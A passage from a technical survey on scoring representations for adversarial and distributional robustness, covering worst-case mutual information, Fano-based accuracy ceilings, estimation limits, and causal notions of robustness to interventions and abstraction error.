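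Stable features can be useless. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector has S(x) = 1 and an unlimited certified radius, but no classifier can use its features to tell a cat from a dog. Judging an encoder before choosing a classifier therefore requires a score that also measures how much information the features keep.

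## Worst-case mutual information as a score for a representation

Zhu and colleagues score an encoder by how much information its features keep under the worst perturbation. They use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For variables with finitely many values,

I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) · log( p(x, z) / (p(x)·p(z)) )

and for continuous variables an integral replaces the sum. This is the KL divergence of the joint distribution from the one that X and Z would have if they were independent. It also equals H(Z) − H(Z|X). The entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z) measures how unpredictable Z is, and H(Z|X) is the average unpredictability that remains once X is known. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin toss carries log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and a choice among ten equally likely labels carries log 10 ≈ 2.303.

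The representation vulnerability of an encoder g at radius ε is the largest drop in information that a change of input distribution can cause:

RV_ε(g) = sup { I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′)) : W_∞(P′, P) ≤ ε }

Here X follows P and X′ follows P′. The first term does not depend on the adversary, so the vulnerability is the ordinary mutual information minus the worst-case mutual information, which is the lowest value over all distributions in the ball. The vulnerability cannot be negative, because the adversary can leave the data unchanged.

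For example, an encoder might output only the sign of an input that is equally likely to be −1, −0.05, 0.05 or 1. The input determines the feature, so H(g(X)|X) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the feature, 0.693 nats. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can push 0.05 below zero. Three quarters of the inputs are then negative, the entropy falls to 0.562 nats, and the vulnerability is 0.131 nats.

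The definition contains no labels, so it applies before anyone has chosen a task. Unlike a latent radius, it does not depend on the scale of the features, because an invertible transformation of Z leaves I(X; Z) unchanged.

Because the score leaves out the labels, it can miss classification errors, as the same example shows. Suppose the label is the sign of the original input. If the adversary swaps −0.05 and 0.05, a classifier based on the sign is wrong half the time. The swap leaves the entropy of the feature at 0.693 nats, so the mutual information does not change. The drop of 0.131 comes from a different, less harmful perturbation.

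### Two Gaussian classes

In a simple model, the vulnerability and the errors are still closely linked. Zhu and colleagues take two equally likely labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and draw x from a Gaussian with mean yθ and covariance Σ. The encoder outputs the sign of wᵀx for some direction w. They compare the encoder's vulnerability with the adversarial gap (AG) of the best classifier that does not ignore the feature. AG is the adversarial risk minus the ordinary error rate.

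Let m be the probability that an input lies close enough to the boundary to cross it. By symmetry, half of this mass lies on each side. The adversary lowers the entropy most by pushing one side's half across, so

RV = log 2 − H₂(½ − m/2), where H₂(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

The adversarial gap counts only the inputs near the boundary that the classifier gets right to begin with. These are at least half of m, since each class is denser on its own side, so AG lies between m/2 and m. Therefore

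log 2 − H₂(½ − AG/2) ≤ RV ≤ log 2 − H₂(½ − AG)

where the upper bound requires AG ≤ ½. The published theorem has the two bounds the wrong way round. A vulnerability of 0.05 nats, for instance, puts the gap between about 16 and 31 percentage points.

A classifier can have a small gap and a high error rate. If w points in a direction where both classes have the same mean and a very large spread, hardly any inputs lie near the boundary. The vulnerability and the gap are then close to zero, but the classifier is right only half the time.

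### A ceiling on robust accuracy

For general data, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound in one direction only. Suppose there are K equally likely labels, and write I_worst for the worst-case information. Then every classifier h satisfies

adversarial risk of h∘g ≥ 1 − (I_worst + log 2) / log K

The proof combines the equality between adversarial risk and the worst error rate in a W_∞ ball with Fano's inequality, a standard result on guessing from limited information:

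1. Choose an adversary that moves X to X′ without looking at the label. Let Ŷ = h(g(X′)) be the classifier's guess and e the probability that it is wrong. The adversarial risk is at least e.
2. Describe the true label Y to someone who knows Ŷ. Saying whether the guess is right takes at most log 2 nats on average. If it is wrong, naming the label takes at most log K more. Hence H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ log 2 + e·log K, which is Fano's inequality in a slightly weakened form.
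3. Since the labels are equally likely, H(Y|Ŷ) = log K − I(Y; Ŷ). Rearranging gives e ≥ 1 − (I(Y; Ŷ) + log 2)/log K.
4. The label influences the guess only through X′ and then g(X′), and processing a variable cannot add information about its source. So I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(X′; g(X′)), and the adversary can bring the right side as close to I_worst as it likes.

Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Zhu and colleagues tested, a robustly trained DenseNet121 had the highest estimated worst-case information, 1.08 nats. With ten classes, the ceiling on its adversarial accuracy is

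(1.08 + 0.693) / 2.303 = 0.770

or 77.0%. This applies to every classifier built on those features, including ones that nobody has trained yet.

The ceiling is loose when information is low. At zero information it is 30.1%, although a classifier can then be right only one time in ten. It reaches 100% at log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats and constrains nothing beyond that. With two labels it is never below 100%, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a hospital that only wants to separate healthy scans from diseased ones.

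A high I_worst does not guarantee a robust classifier, although a low I_worst rules one out. Suppose an encoder records only which of ten equally likely background colours an image has, the colour is unrelated to the label, and no allowed perturbation changes it. The worst-case information is 2.303 nats, well above the value at which the ceiling on accuracy disappears, but the best classifier on this feature is right only 10% of the time. Copying the input, g(x) = x, also loses no information, but the classifier still has to solve the original problem.

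Zhu and colleagues note that the argument extends to W_p balls if the worst-case error rate in the ball replaces adversarial risk.

### The experiments of 2020

To estimate mutual information from samples, Zhu and colleagues used MINE, a method that trains a second network T to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. It rests on the formula

I(X; Z) = sup over T of { E[T(x, z)] − log E[exp T(x, z̃)] }

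where z is the feature of x and z̃ is the feature of an independently drawn input. Apart from sampling error, each choice of T gives a lower bound on the information. For the worst case, the algorithm alternates between two tasks. It moves each image by seven gradient steps, within 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, to lower the estimate, and then adjusts T to raise it.

They computed the vulnerability of the logits, a network's ten class scores, for several standard architectures. The networks had either ordinary training or adversarial training at radius 2/255 or 8/255. Networks with lower vulnerability fairly consistently had a smaller gap between natural and adversarial accuracy. The logits are a favourable place to look for such a link, because the network's answer is simply the class with the largest score.

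The robust networks had adversarial accuracies of around 50%, with upper bounds of about 75%. For standard networks, the estimated worst-case information and the adversarial accuracy were both close to zero, and the upper bounds were around 30%. Zhu and colleagues call the bound reasonably tight, but it exceeds the measured accuracy by 25 to 30 points, so it is more useful for identifying encoders with very poor robustness than for ranking moderately robust ones.

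They also used the score for training. Maximizing I(X; g(X)) − β·RV_ε(g) with β = 1 cancels the ordinary information and leaves

max over g of min over P′ in the ball of I(X′; g(X′))

Training an encoder this way needs no labels. On CIFAR-10, they trained one with 64 output features, froze it, and then used labels to train a small two-layer classifier on top. The baseline encoder came from an earlier method by Hjelm and colleagues that maximizes ordinary mutual information. In the table, "robust" means that the classifier was trained adversarially.

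| Encoder | Classifier | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information | Standard | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary information | Robust | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| Worst-case information | Standard | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Worst-case information | Robust | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Full supervision, standard training | – | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| Full supervision, adversarial training | – | 70.7% | 40.5% |

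The second row supports the idea behind the theorem. Adversarial training of the classifier did not make up for a fragile encoder, and it halved the natural accuracy. The encoder trained for the worst case did better even with an ordinary classifier. On MNIST, the same method trailed full supervision by a much wider margin, with 60.6% adversarial accuracy against 95.7%.

These accuracies date from 2020 and come from a seven-step gradient attack. A stronger attack might lower them. In Le and colleagues' tests, the most robust CIFAR-10 network kept 73.82% accuracy under a pointwise attack at the same radius, and its training used labels throughout.

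### Errors in the estimate

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm searches only part of the W_∞ ball. It moves each sample point as a whole to one new place, but the ball also contains distributions that split a point's mass. Gradient descent may also miss the worst places. Any distribution in the ball still gives a valid ceiling if we know its mutual information exactly, so a poor search only makes the ceiling higher than necessary.

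Underestimating the information is more serious, because it makes the ceiling too low. This appears to have happened in the published results. Zhu and colleagues report ordinary information of at most 1.25 nats for the logits of standard CIFAR-10 networks. At radius zero, their theorem then limits ordinary accuracy to (1.25 + 0.693)/2.303 = 84.4%. Yet their simple fully supervised network reached 86.3%, which requires at least 1.29 nats. The 77.0% ceiling is therefore an estimate, and the true ceiling may be higher.

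The number of samples needed to confirm a lower bound on mutual information grows exponentially with the bound. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound computed from N samples cannot exceed about 2 log N + 5 if it must hold with high confidence for every distribution. This limit applies to the formula behind MINE. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a ceiling of log N, so confirming 20 nats would take almost 500 million samples. It proposes measuring dependence with a Wasserstein distance instead, which makes the score sensitive to the scale of the features again.

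Sample size alone does not explain the shortfall here, because the batches of 128 images that Zhu and colleagues used would allow up to log 128 ≈ 4.85 nats under the stricter limit. More likely, the network T could not learn to match logits to images any better.

### When the information is infinite

A deeper objection is that mutual information is usually infinite when the encoder is deterministic and the features are continuous. For a deterministic encoder, it equals the entropy of the features, which is usually infinite for continuous features. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that the information is infinite for deep networks with continuous inputs and outputs. If we divide the range of a continuous feature into k equally likely cells, the input determines the cell, so it carries at least log k nats about the feature, and k can be as large as we like.

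If the inputs are bounded, the worst-case information is finite even when the ordinary information is infinite. The adversary can round each input to the nearest point of a finite grid that has a point within ε of every input, so the perturbed data take finitely many values. Whenever the ordinary information is infinite, the vulnerability is therefore infinite for good and bad encoders alike, and we can't use it to compare them. The lower bound on adversarial risk and the training objective both remain usable if we state them in terms of I_worst. The Gaussian theorem is unaffected, because its features take only two values.

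One reply is that digital images are never continuous, so *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) assumes finitely many possible inputs. This assumption covers any implementation on a computer and keeps the information finite, but a finite value can still be uninformative. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that, for discrete inputs and common activation functions such as tanh, the information is a constant that does not depend on the network's weights. If 10,000 test photographs all have different logits, the information on that set is log 10,000 ≈ 9.21 nats, however well the network was trained.

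An adversary would have to merge the photographs into about five equally large groups with identical logits to lower the mutual information from 9.21 nats to below 1.61, where the ceiling starts to matter. This may be feasible against an undefended network, whose ten logits respond strongly to small changes in 3,072 pixel values. It is much harder against a robust network, so the true worst-case information of the DenseNet121 could be well above 1.08 nats.

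The training objective has a related weakness. With finitely many inputs, an encoder's features can't have more entropy than the inputs, whatever the adversary does. Copying the input therefore maximizes the worst-case information, as does any other encoder that never maps two inputs to the same feature. The improvement in the table must come partly from the narrow encoder and from an estimator that gives higher scores to features a network can easily match to images. Both may be useful biases, but neither is part of the definition of worst-case mutual information.

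Practical estimates of mutual information often measure how the features are arranged in space. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) explains this for estimators that sort features into bins. If a bin is wider than the spacing within a class but narrower than the spacing between classes, the estimate roughly reflects the number of clusters. With wider bins, most points share a bin and the estimate is close to zero. Unlike the true mutual information, the estimate also depends on scale, because multiplying the features by 10 spreads them over more bins of the same width.

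Adding noise to the features is another remedy. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) examines networks with dropout, which disturbs the units at random, and with Gaussian noise. Noise can make the information finite, and with Gaussian noise the information falls as the noisy clouds around different data points overlap more. The information again depends on the scale of the features. A Gaussian feature with standard deviation s, plus noise with standard deviation 1, has information ½·log(1 + s²), which is 0.35 nats at s = 1 and 2.31 at s = 10. In September 2026, *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still listed infinite or constant information as the normal outcome for deterministic networks.

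### Scores that use labels or collisions

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2022) later extended worst-case mutual information to graphs in *Unsupervised Adversarially Robust Representation Learning on Graphs*, and reported an average gain of 16.5% over existing methods on three tasks under attack. In *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024) condition the information on a private attribute such as race or income, so that revealing the attribute does not raise the encoder's score. They still use MINE and a restricted search, so the estimation errors remain.

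Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, object that features can score well by recording the attack. Let S be the original data, S′ the attacked data and Z′ the features of S′. Then

I(S′; Z′) = I(S′; Z′ | S) + I(S; Z′)

The first term measures the representation's information about what the attacker added, and the second measures its information about the original. If an attacker puts one of four random stickers on each image and the encoder records only the sticker, the total is 1.39 nats even though the second term is zero. They therefore reward the second term and penalize the first. The objection holds for random attacks, but if the attack is a fixed function of the original, the original S determines the attacked input S′, so the first term is zero.

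Bringing in the label removes the infinity. The information that features carry about one of K labels is at most log K, even for a deterministic encoder. Wang, Aeron and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory*, prove that, over a closed convex set of distributions on finitely many inputs and labels,

min over classifiers of worst-case cross-entropy = max over distributions of H(Y|X)

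In one of their examples, the inputs 0, 2 and 4 are equally likely, each has its own label, and the adversary may move an input by 1. The best attack sends 0 to 1, 4 to 3, and 2 to either 1 or 3 at random, which leaves 0.637 nats of uncertainty about the label. No classifier can have a worst-case cross-entropy below this value, and one classifier achieves it. An attack that always sends 2 to the same place leaves at most 0.462 nats of uncertainty.

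The same argument applies to a fixed encoder if we replace H(Y|X) with H(Y|g(X)). Because the result is an equality, we can also use it to show that an encoder is good enough. If the worst-case uncertainty about the label is 0.05 nats, some classifier on those features has a worst-case error rate of at most 0.05/0.693, or 7.2%. However, the score now applies to only one task, and finding the worst distribution is still hard.

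*Specify Robust Causal Representation from Mixed Observations* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) also uses information about the label, but it perturbs the features directly. The paper defines a Wasserstein ball around each feature vector. In practice, the method runs a gradient attack on each vector and uses cross-entropy in place of the information, which makes it close to latent adversarial training. On one set of song ratings, its accuracy under such attacks was 60.0%, compared with 51.9% for an ordinary network. A similar robust method without the paper's term for simulated interventions reached 59.1%, so that term contributed little.

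A more direct way to prove an encoder inadequate is to look for collisions, which are pairs of examples from different classes that the adversary can move, each within its radius, to the same features. No classifier on those features can get both examples right, and the probabilities it gives to the two correct labels sum to at most 1. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, use these collisions to bound the loss. They minimize it subject to all these constraints, which gives a lower bound for every classifier built on the encoder. The method extends *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021), which bounds the loss for classifiers that receive the whole input.

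For a linear encoder and Euclidean distance, the radius needed for a collision is half the distance between the two examples after removing the directions that the encoder ignores. If the examples are (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a collision between the inputs needs a radius of 0.5. If the encoder keeps only the first coordinate, a collision between their representations needs a radius of 0.3.

For ReLU networks, Bhagoji and colleagues search for collisions by solving a series of convex problems, moving from one linear piece of the network to the next. Missed collisions make their bound looser but leave it valid, whereas an underestimate from MINE can produce an invalid bound. Their bound also works for two classes, where the bound from Fano's inequality is vacuous, but it applies only to the examples in the data set, not to the population they were drawn from.

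The experiments used two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. In some networks, linear layers that reduce dimensions and ReLU units, which discard negative values, made the features significantly less robust. At certain layers, the adversarial training method TRADES produced somewhat less robust features than standard adversarial training.

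## What worst-case robustness to interventions means

So far the adversary has moved inputs or features by a limited distance, regardless of what produced them. In a causal model, it can also force a variable to a value (an intervention), change the distribution of the noise terms (the environment), or ignore the causes and alter the feature vector directly. "Worst-case robustness to interventions" is ambiguous until we specify which of these changes the adversary can make, because an encoder can be robust to one but not another.

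The drug model from earlier, with dose X1 = U1 and response X2 = 3·X1 + U2, is an example of this. Suppose an encoder outputs the dose, the response, or the residual X2 − 3·X1, the part of the response the dose does not explain. The table gives the furthest each adversary can move the feature's mean.

| Adversary | Dose | Response | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the dose anywhere from −2 to 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
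| Sets the response anywhere from −2 to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changes the environment by up to 0.1 in W_2 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Moves the feature itself by up to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dose and the residual differ in the first two rows, where each intervention shifts only one of them, but they look equally robust in the last two. Setting the dose leaves the residual equal to U2, so its mean stays at zero. Setting the response to 2 changes the residual to 2 − 3·U1, which has mean 2, and doesn't affect the dose. The last row is 0.1 throughout because an adversary that moves the feature directly bypasses the causal model. Interventions have no natural radius, so the adversary has to choose from a list of allowed interventions instead.

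Researchers also use "intervention" for a milder change, called a shift intervention, that adds a number to a variable and leaves its causes in place. When the noise is additive, as it is here, adding 0.1 to the response is the same as adding 0.1 to U2, so a shift intervention is a change of environment.

Some methods train for robustness to interventions without computing a worst case. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) trains an encoder so that, when someone sets a variable, that variable's features become statistically independent of the features of variables it does not influence. For linear models, the paper gives conditions on the share of interventional training data under which enforcing this independence lowers test error on interventional data.

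### The interventional robustness score

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) defines a score for the first kind of adversary. In its example, a robot that grasps objects needs features that describe shape, and these should not change when only the colour does. Shape is the wanted factor and colour is a nuisance factor. The factors may share a common cause but may not cause one another.

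Let Z be the feature. The score takes four steps:

1. Set the wanted factor to a value a, and compare the mean of Z with its mean after also setting the nuisance factor to b. The distance between the two means is the post-interventional disagreement.
2. Take the supremum over b.
3. Average the result over a, weighting each value by how often it occurs.
4. Divide by the furthest that the mean of Z can move from its overall average when the adversary sets every factor, and subtract the ratio from 1.

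A score of 1 means the nuisance factor never moves the feature's mean, and a score of 0 means no robustness. Because of the division, multiplying the features by 10 does not change the score.

For example, let shape and colour each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let Z = shape + 0.2·colour. Once shape is set, Z averages shape + 0.1, and setting colour as well moves it up or down by 0.1. The overall mean of Z is 0.6 and the values furthest from it are 0.6 away, so the score is 1 − 0.1/0.6 = 0.83. If only 1% of objects have colour 1, the score drops to 1 − 0.198/0.698 = 0.72, because the supremum gives a rare colour full weight. The mutual information between Z and colour also falls, from 0.693 to 0.056 nats, so by that measure Z appears less dependent on colour.

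Suter and colleagues found the same disagreement in trained networks. They compared five kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE), each with ten features, on images of simple shapes that varied in shape, size, orientation and position. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE tied for the best score on a measure based on mutual information, at 0.92, but their robustness scores were 0.72 and 0.51. The ordinary VAE scored 0.90 on the same measure and had the lowest robustness score, 0.33. One feature learned by a fourth method ranked in the top third by mutual information but in the bottom 4% by robustness. It tracked size almost linearly, but changes in position or orientation could also change its value greatly.

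The adversary intervenes to set factors because ordinary statistics can mix their effects. If a 3D printer makes most cubes in red, the features of red objects differ from those of other objects partly because of their shape. Suter and colleagues correct for this without new experiments by reweighting labelled data, which takes time proportional to the size of the data set. However, the data must carry labels for every factor, and the supremum covers only nuisance values that occur in the data. The result is an estimate, and a colour absent from the data could move the feature further. The score also compares only means. If a colour makes a feature jump up or down with equal probability, the mean does not change and the score is still 1.

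### Causal abstractions and their error

The score covers one group of features at a time. Coarse variables can also form their own causal model, in which interventions may not have the same effects as in the detailed model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses El Niño as an example. The detailed model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points in the equatorial Pacific, and wind affects temperature. The coarse model has one variable for wind and one for temperature, and El Niño is one state of the temperature variable.

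An abstraction map τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, and a second map ω does the same for interventions. We can then predict the coarse effect of a detailed intervention in two ways:

1. Intervene in the detailed model and apply τ to the resulting distribution.
2. Translate the intervention with ω and carry it out in the coarse model.

The abstraction error is the distance between the two resulting distributions.

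Some interventions on a detailed model have no counterpart in a coarse one. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes 99 voters in three groups, where the coarse model records only each group's total vote. Running an advertisement makes sense in both models, but forcing the third voter to vote yes doesn't make sense in the coarse one, because it isn't clear what the group's total should then be. Each model therefore comes with a set of allowed interventions. A strong abstraction allows every intervention on the coarse variables, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) explains.

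An abstraction can have low error without being useful. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) compares a coarse model with an error of 0.385 to a single-state model. The single-state model has zero error because only one state is possible, but it carries no information, like the constant encoder from earlier.

### One environment, all environments or a chosen set

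An exact abstraction has zero error for every allowed intervention in one fixed environment. This can happen by luck. Suppose patients take two drugs in doses X1 and X2, which are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the response is Y = X1 + 3·X2. A coarse model records only the total dose S and uses the equation

Y = 2·S + W

where W is Gaussian noise with variance 2, independent of S. Both models then give S a variance of 2, Y a variance of 10 and the pair a covariance of 4, so they agree exactly when nobody intervenes on the doses.

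The agreement depends on the two drug doses varying equally. If the variance of the second dose rises to 3, the response increases by an average of 2.5 per unit of total dose, and the coarse equation cannot reproduce this while its noise terms stay independent. The coarse model also mispredicts some interventions on the doses. Setting the doses to (2, 0) gives a response of 2 and setting them to (0, 2) gives 6, but the coarse model predicts a mean of 4 for both because the total dose is 2 in each case.

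Beckers and Halpern's objection to exact abstractions in general is that a convenient distribution can hide important differences between models. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) adds that when several detailed states have the same probability, an abstraction map can shuffle them and remain exact, even if the shuffled version has no causal meaning.

Beckers and Halpern therefore define uniform transformations, which require that for every environment of the detailed model, some environment of the coarse model makes the abstraction exact. This requirement relates the equations of the two models rather than one pair of distributions. One way to guarantee it is to match each value of the detailed noise with a value of the coarse noise so that, under every allowed intervention, abstracting the detailed model's state gives the state the coarse model reaches under the corresponding intervention.

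Felekis and colleagues argue that nobody can learn a uniform abstraction from data, because this would require infinitely many environments, some of them physically unattainable. They propose a compromise called a (ρ, ι)-abstraction. Here ρ is no longer the transport budget but a pair of environments, one for each model, and ι is an intervention. The two routes must agree for every ρ in a chosen set A and every ι in a chosen set I. The set A might contain the environments a hospital considers plausible, or a Wasserstein ball around the one it has observed.

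Felekis and colleagues say their definition gives exact abstractions at radius zero and uniform abstractions as the radius grows without limit. The second claim doesn't hold, because their set A pairs every allowed detailed environment with every allowed coarse one, whereas a uniform abstraction needs only one suitable coarse environment for each detailed one.

The difference matters even for two identical models. Let the detailed model be X = U and the coarse model X′ = U′, let τ leave values unchanged, and give both noise terms the same distribution, so that the abstraction is exact. If each environment can move by 0.1 in W_2, the adversary can raise U by 0.1 and lower U′ by 0.1, which puts the two distributions 0.2 apart. Zero error over such a set is therefore impossible whenever the coarse environment can vary and the allowed interventions include doing nothing.

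Moving the two descriptions separately makes sense if the errors come from estimating the two environments on separate samples, but less sense for a real change in the patients, which would affect both descriptions together.

### Averages and suprema

Let e(ρ, ι) be the abstraction error for one pair of environments and one intervention. Felekis and colleagues define the general error by combining these values twice:

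abstraction error = (aggregate over ρ in A) of (aggregate over ι in I) of e(ρ, ι)

The aggregates over environments and over interventions can each be a mean or a supremum. Earlier work kept the environment fixed, so it needed only an aggregate over interventions. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) and *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) both take the maximum, and some other methods take the mean. Felekis and colleagues train their method, DiRoCA, on the supremum over environments of the mean over interventions, partly because it is easier to compute. In tests, they report means over both.

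Three of the possible worst cases always come in the same order:

sup over ρ of mean over ι ≤ mean over ι of sup over ρ ≤ sup over ρ and ι

For the first inequality, take any fixed ρ. For each ι, e(ρ, ι) is at most the supremum of the error over all environments, so the mean of e(ρ, ι) over ι is at most the mean of those suprema. This bound holds for every ρ, so it also holds for the supremum over ρ. The second inequality holds because each of those suprema is at most the overall supremum, so their mean is too.

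In the first quantity, the adversary chooses one environment and must use it for all interventions, while in the second it sees each intervention before choosing the worst environment for it. The two quantities are equal when one environment is the worst for every intervention. The score of Suter and colleagues has the second form, since it takes a supremum over the nuisance factor and then a mean over the wanted factor.

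The gap between the first and the last can be very large. Suppose doctors give a standard dose 99% of the time and an emergency dose 1% of the time, and there are two possible environments with these errors:

| Intervention | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose (99%) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Emergency dose (1%) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean over interventions | 0.198 | 0.1 | 0.298 |

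The supremum of the means is 0.198, the mean of the suprema is 0.298, and the supremum over both is 10. A hospital that knows only the first number could think the coarse model is reliable and use it in an emergency, where its error may be 50 times as large.

If every intervention has a known weight, the supremum of the means still bounds the overall supremum. An intervention with probability q contributes q times its error to the mean, so its error is at most the supremum of the means divided by q. For the emergency dose, this limit is 0.198/0.01 = 19.8. With two equally likely interventions, the overall supremum is at most twice the supremum of the means. The bound therefore depends on the weights as well as the radius. Felekis and colleagues note that earlier methods weighted all interventions equally, although some matter much more than others in policy.

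### Learning the set from past shifts

A Wasserstein ball in the usual Euclidean distance treats all directions alike. If a hospital has data from several sites, the differences between them show which directions have varied in the past. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, build the uncertainty set from these differences. They assume that an unknown encoder turns the inputs into latent variables, which follow a linear causal model together with the outcome. One site serves as the reference, and each other site e adds a random shift δ_e that is independent of the noise. A new site may add any independent shift v with

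E[vvᵀ] ⪯ s · Σ ω_e E[δ_e δ_eᵀ]

The weights ω_e sum to 1, s is a chosen strength, and ⪯ means that the mean squared shift in every direction is at most the value of the right side in that direction. If the training sites differ only in how much their doctors prescribe, the set allows large shifts in the dose and none in the response.

The worst-case squared error has a simple form. Let R_0 be the error at the reference site and R_e the error at site e. Then

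worst-case error = R_0 + s · Σ ω_e (R_e − R_0)

At s = 1 the worst-case error is the weighted average of the errors at the training sites, and above 1 the formula extrapolates beyond those sites. For example, if the reference error is 1, a second site has an error of 1.5, the weights are equal and s = 4, the worst-case error is 1 + 4·½·0.5 = 2. The formula depends only on prediction errors, so rescaling or mixing the features does not affect it if the regression coefficients change to match. It therefore avoids the scale problem of balls in a latent space.

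This adversary is much weaker than a Wasserstein one because its shifts are independent. In the earlier example, the Wasserstein adversary raised the loss to 1.44 by stretching each point in the direction of its existing error. An independent shift of the same root-mean-square size, 0.1, cannot do this and raises the loss only to 1 + 0.2² = 1.04. Sola and colleagues consider Wasserstein balls overly conservative. They may be right for new hospitals, but their set would exclude a fault that grows with the measured value.

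Their method first learns the latent variables with an autoencoder and then fits a linear predictor to minimize the worst-case error. They prove that no square-integrable predictor has a lower worst-case error. The proof assumes that the encoder recovers the true latent variables up to an invertible linear map and a constant, that the noise and the shifts have elliptical distributions (a family that includes the Gaussian), and that the average shift meets a certain condition. They tested the method on gene activity in human cells, training on 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten kinds of genetic intervention. On interventions that targeted other genes, it generally predicted better than ordinary training and than invariant risk minimization, which is designed to withstand arbitrarily strong shifts. The results changed little once s was above 10.

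### Keeping one mechanism fixed

In *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, Visentin and Cheridito (2025) prove that the best predictor based only on the target's direct causes is also the best in the worst case. Their adversary is not limited by a radius and may change everything except how the target depends on those causes, but it cannot give the causes values outside the range seen in training.

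In the proof, the adversary makes all other variables independent of the target and its causes. These variables then carry no information about the target, so a predictor that uses them cannot beat one that ignores them.

This protection can make predictions much less accurate when no one intervenes. Suppose a laboratory reading equals the patient's response plus noise with variance 0.01. Predicting the response from the dose alone has a mean squared error of 1, while adding the reading cuts it to about 0.01. If someone resets the instrument so that it always shows 100, the predictor that uses the reading is off by almost 100, while the dose-only predictor is unaffected. The dose-only predictor is therefore the better one by the theorem's worst-case criterion, but it is a poor choice for a hospital whose instruments are reliable.

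Visentin and Cheridito also show that a small change in ordinary Wasserstein distance can remove a causal relationship. Suppose X is −0.001 or 0.001 with equal probability, and Y is the sign of X. Moving every X to 0 while leaving Y unchanged shifts the distribution by only 0.001 in W_1, but the lowest mean squared error for predicting Y from X rises from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz bound still holds, because a predictor with zero error on the original distribution needs a slope of 1,000.

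The G-causal Wasserstein distance, where G is the causal graph, rules out this kind of move by allowing only couplings that respect the graph in both directions. Once the coupling has matched the values of X, it must match the values of Y using their distributions given X. Before the move, X = 0.001 implies Y = 1, while afterwards Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so half the mass has to travel a distance of about 2, and the G-causal distance is about 1. Visentin and Cheridito prove that, for convex problems with a locally Lipschitz loss, the best achievable loss is continuous with respect to this distance. Their normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns noise into artificial data one variable at a time, also follows the graph, which the user has to supply.

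### Pricing moves with counterfactuals

The ground cost can also carry causal information. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, study predictions that should not depend on a sensitive attribute such as gender. In their example, gender G is 1 for men and 0 for women, and

education = G + U_E

income = G + 2·education + U_I

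A man with education 1 and income 1 has U_E = 0 and U_I = −2. His counterfactual twin, a woman with the same noise terms, has education 0 and income −2. Their differences in education and income add up to 4, even though the twins differ only in gender and its effects. Ehyaei and colleagues set the distance between twins to zero and measure all other moves by changes in the noise terms for education and income. Raising U_E by 0.05 is then a move of 0.05, while the ordinary distance is 0.15 because income rises too.

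The adversary can therefore replace anyone with a twin at zero transport cost. Even at radius zero, the worst-case risk is the average loss after replacing each person with the twin who has the highest loss, rather than the ordinary risk. The duality theorem still holds with an additional search over twins. The transport cost depends on the equations, so a mistake in the effect of gender on education would make the wrong people twins.

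*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) extends the idea to the whole ball. It keeps the structural equations and allows only environments with independent noise terms, coupled one noise term at a time. The resulting ball of observed variables is the image of a ball of environments, so a radius on one converts exactly into a radius on the other once the ground cost is also translated. This ball lies inside the G-causal ball, which lies inside the ordinary Wasserstein ball of the same radius.

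An experiment with a two-variable model of age and education estimated how much the worst-case loss rises when the adversary must respect the graph but not the equations. For the squared difference between the variables, the increase was 5.5% at radius 0.1 and 29.6% at radius 0.4. For the absolute value of the sum, it was about 1% or less. These percentages are rough because the search covered 10,000 random distributions in each ball and may have underestimated both worst-case losses.

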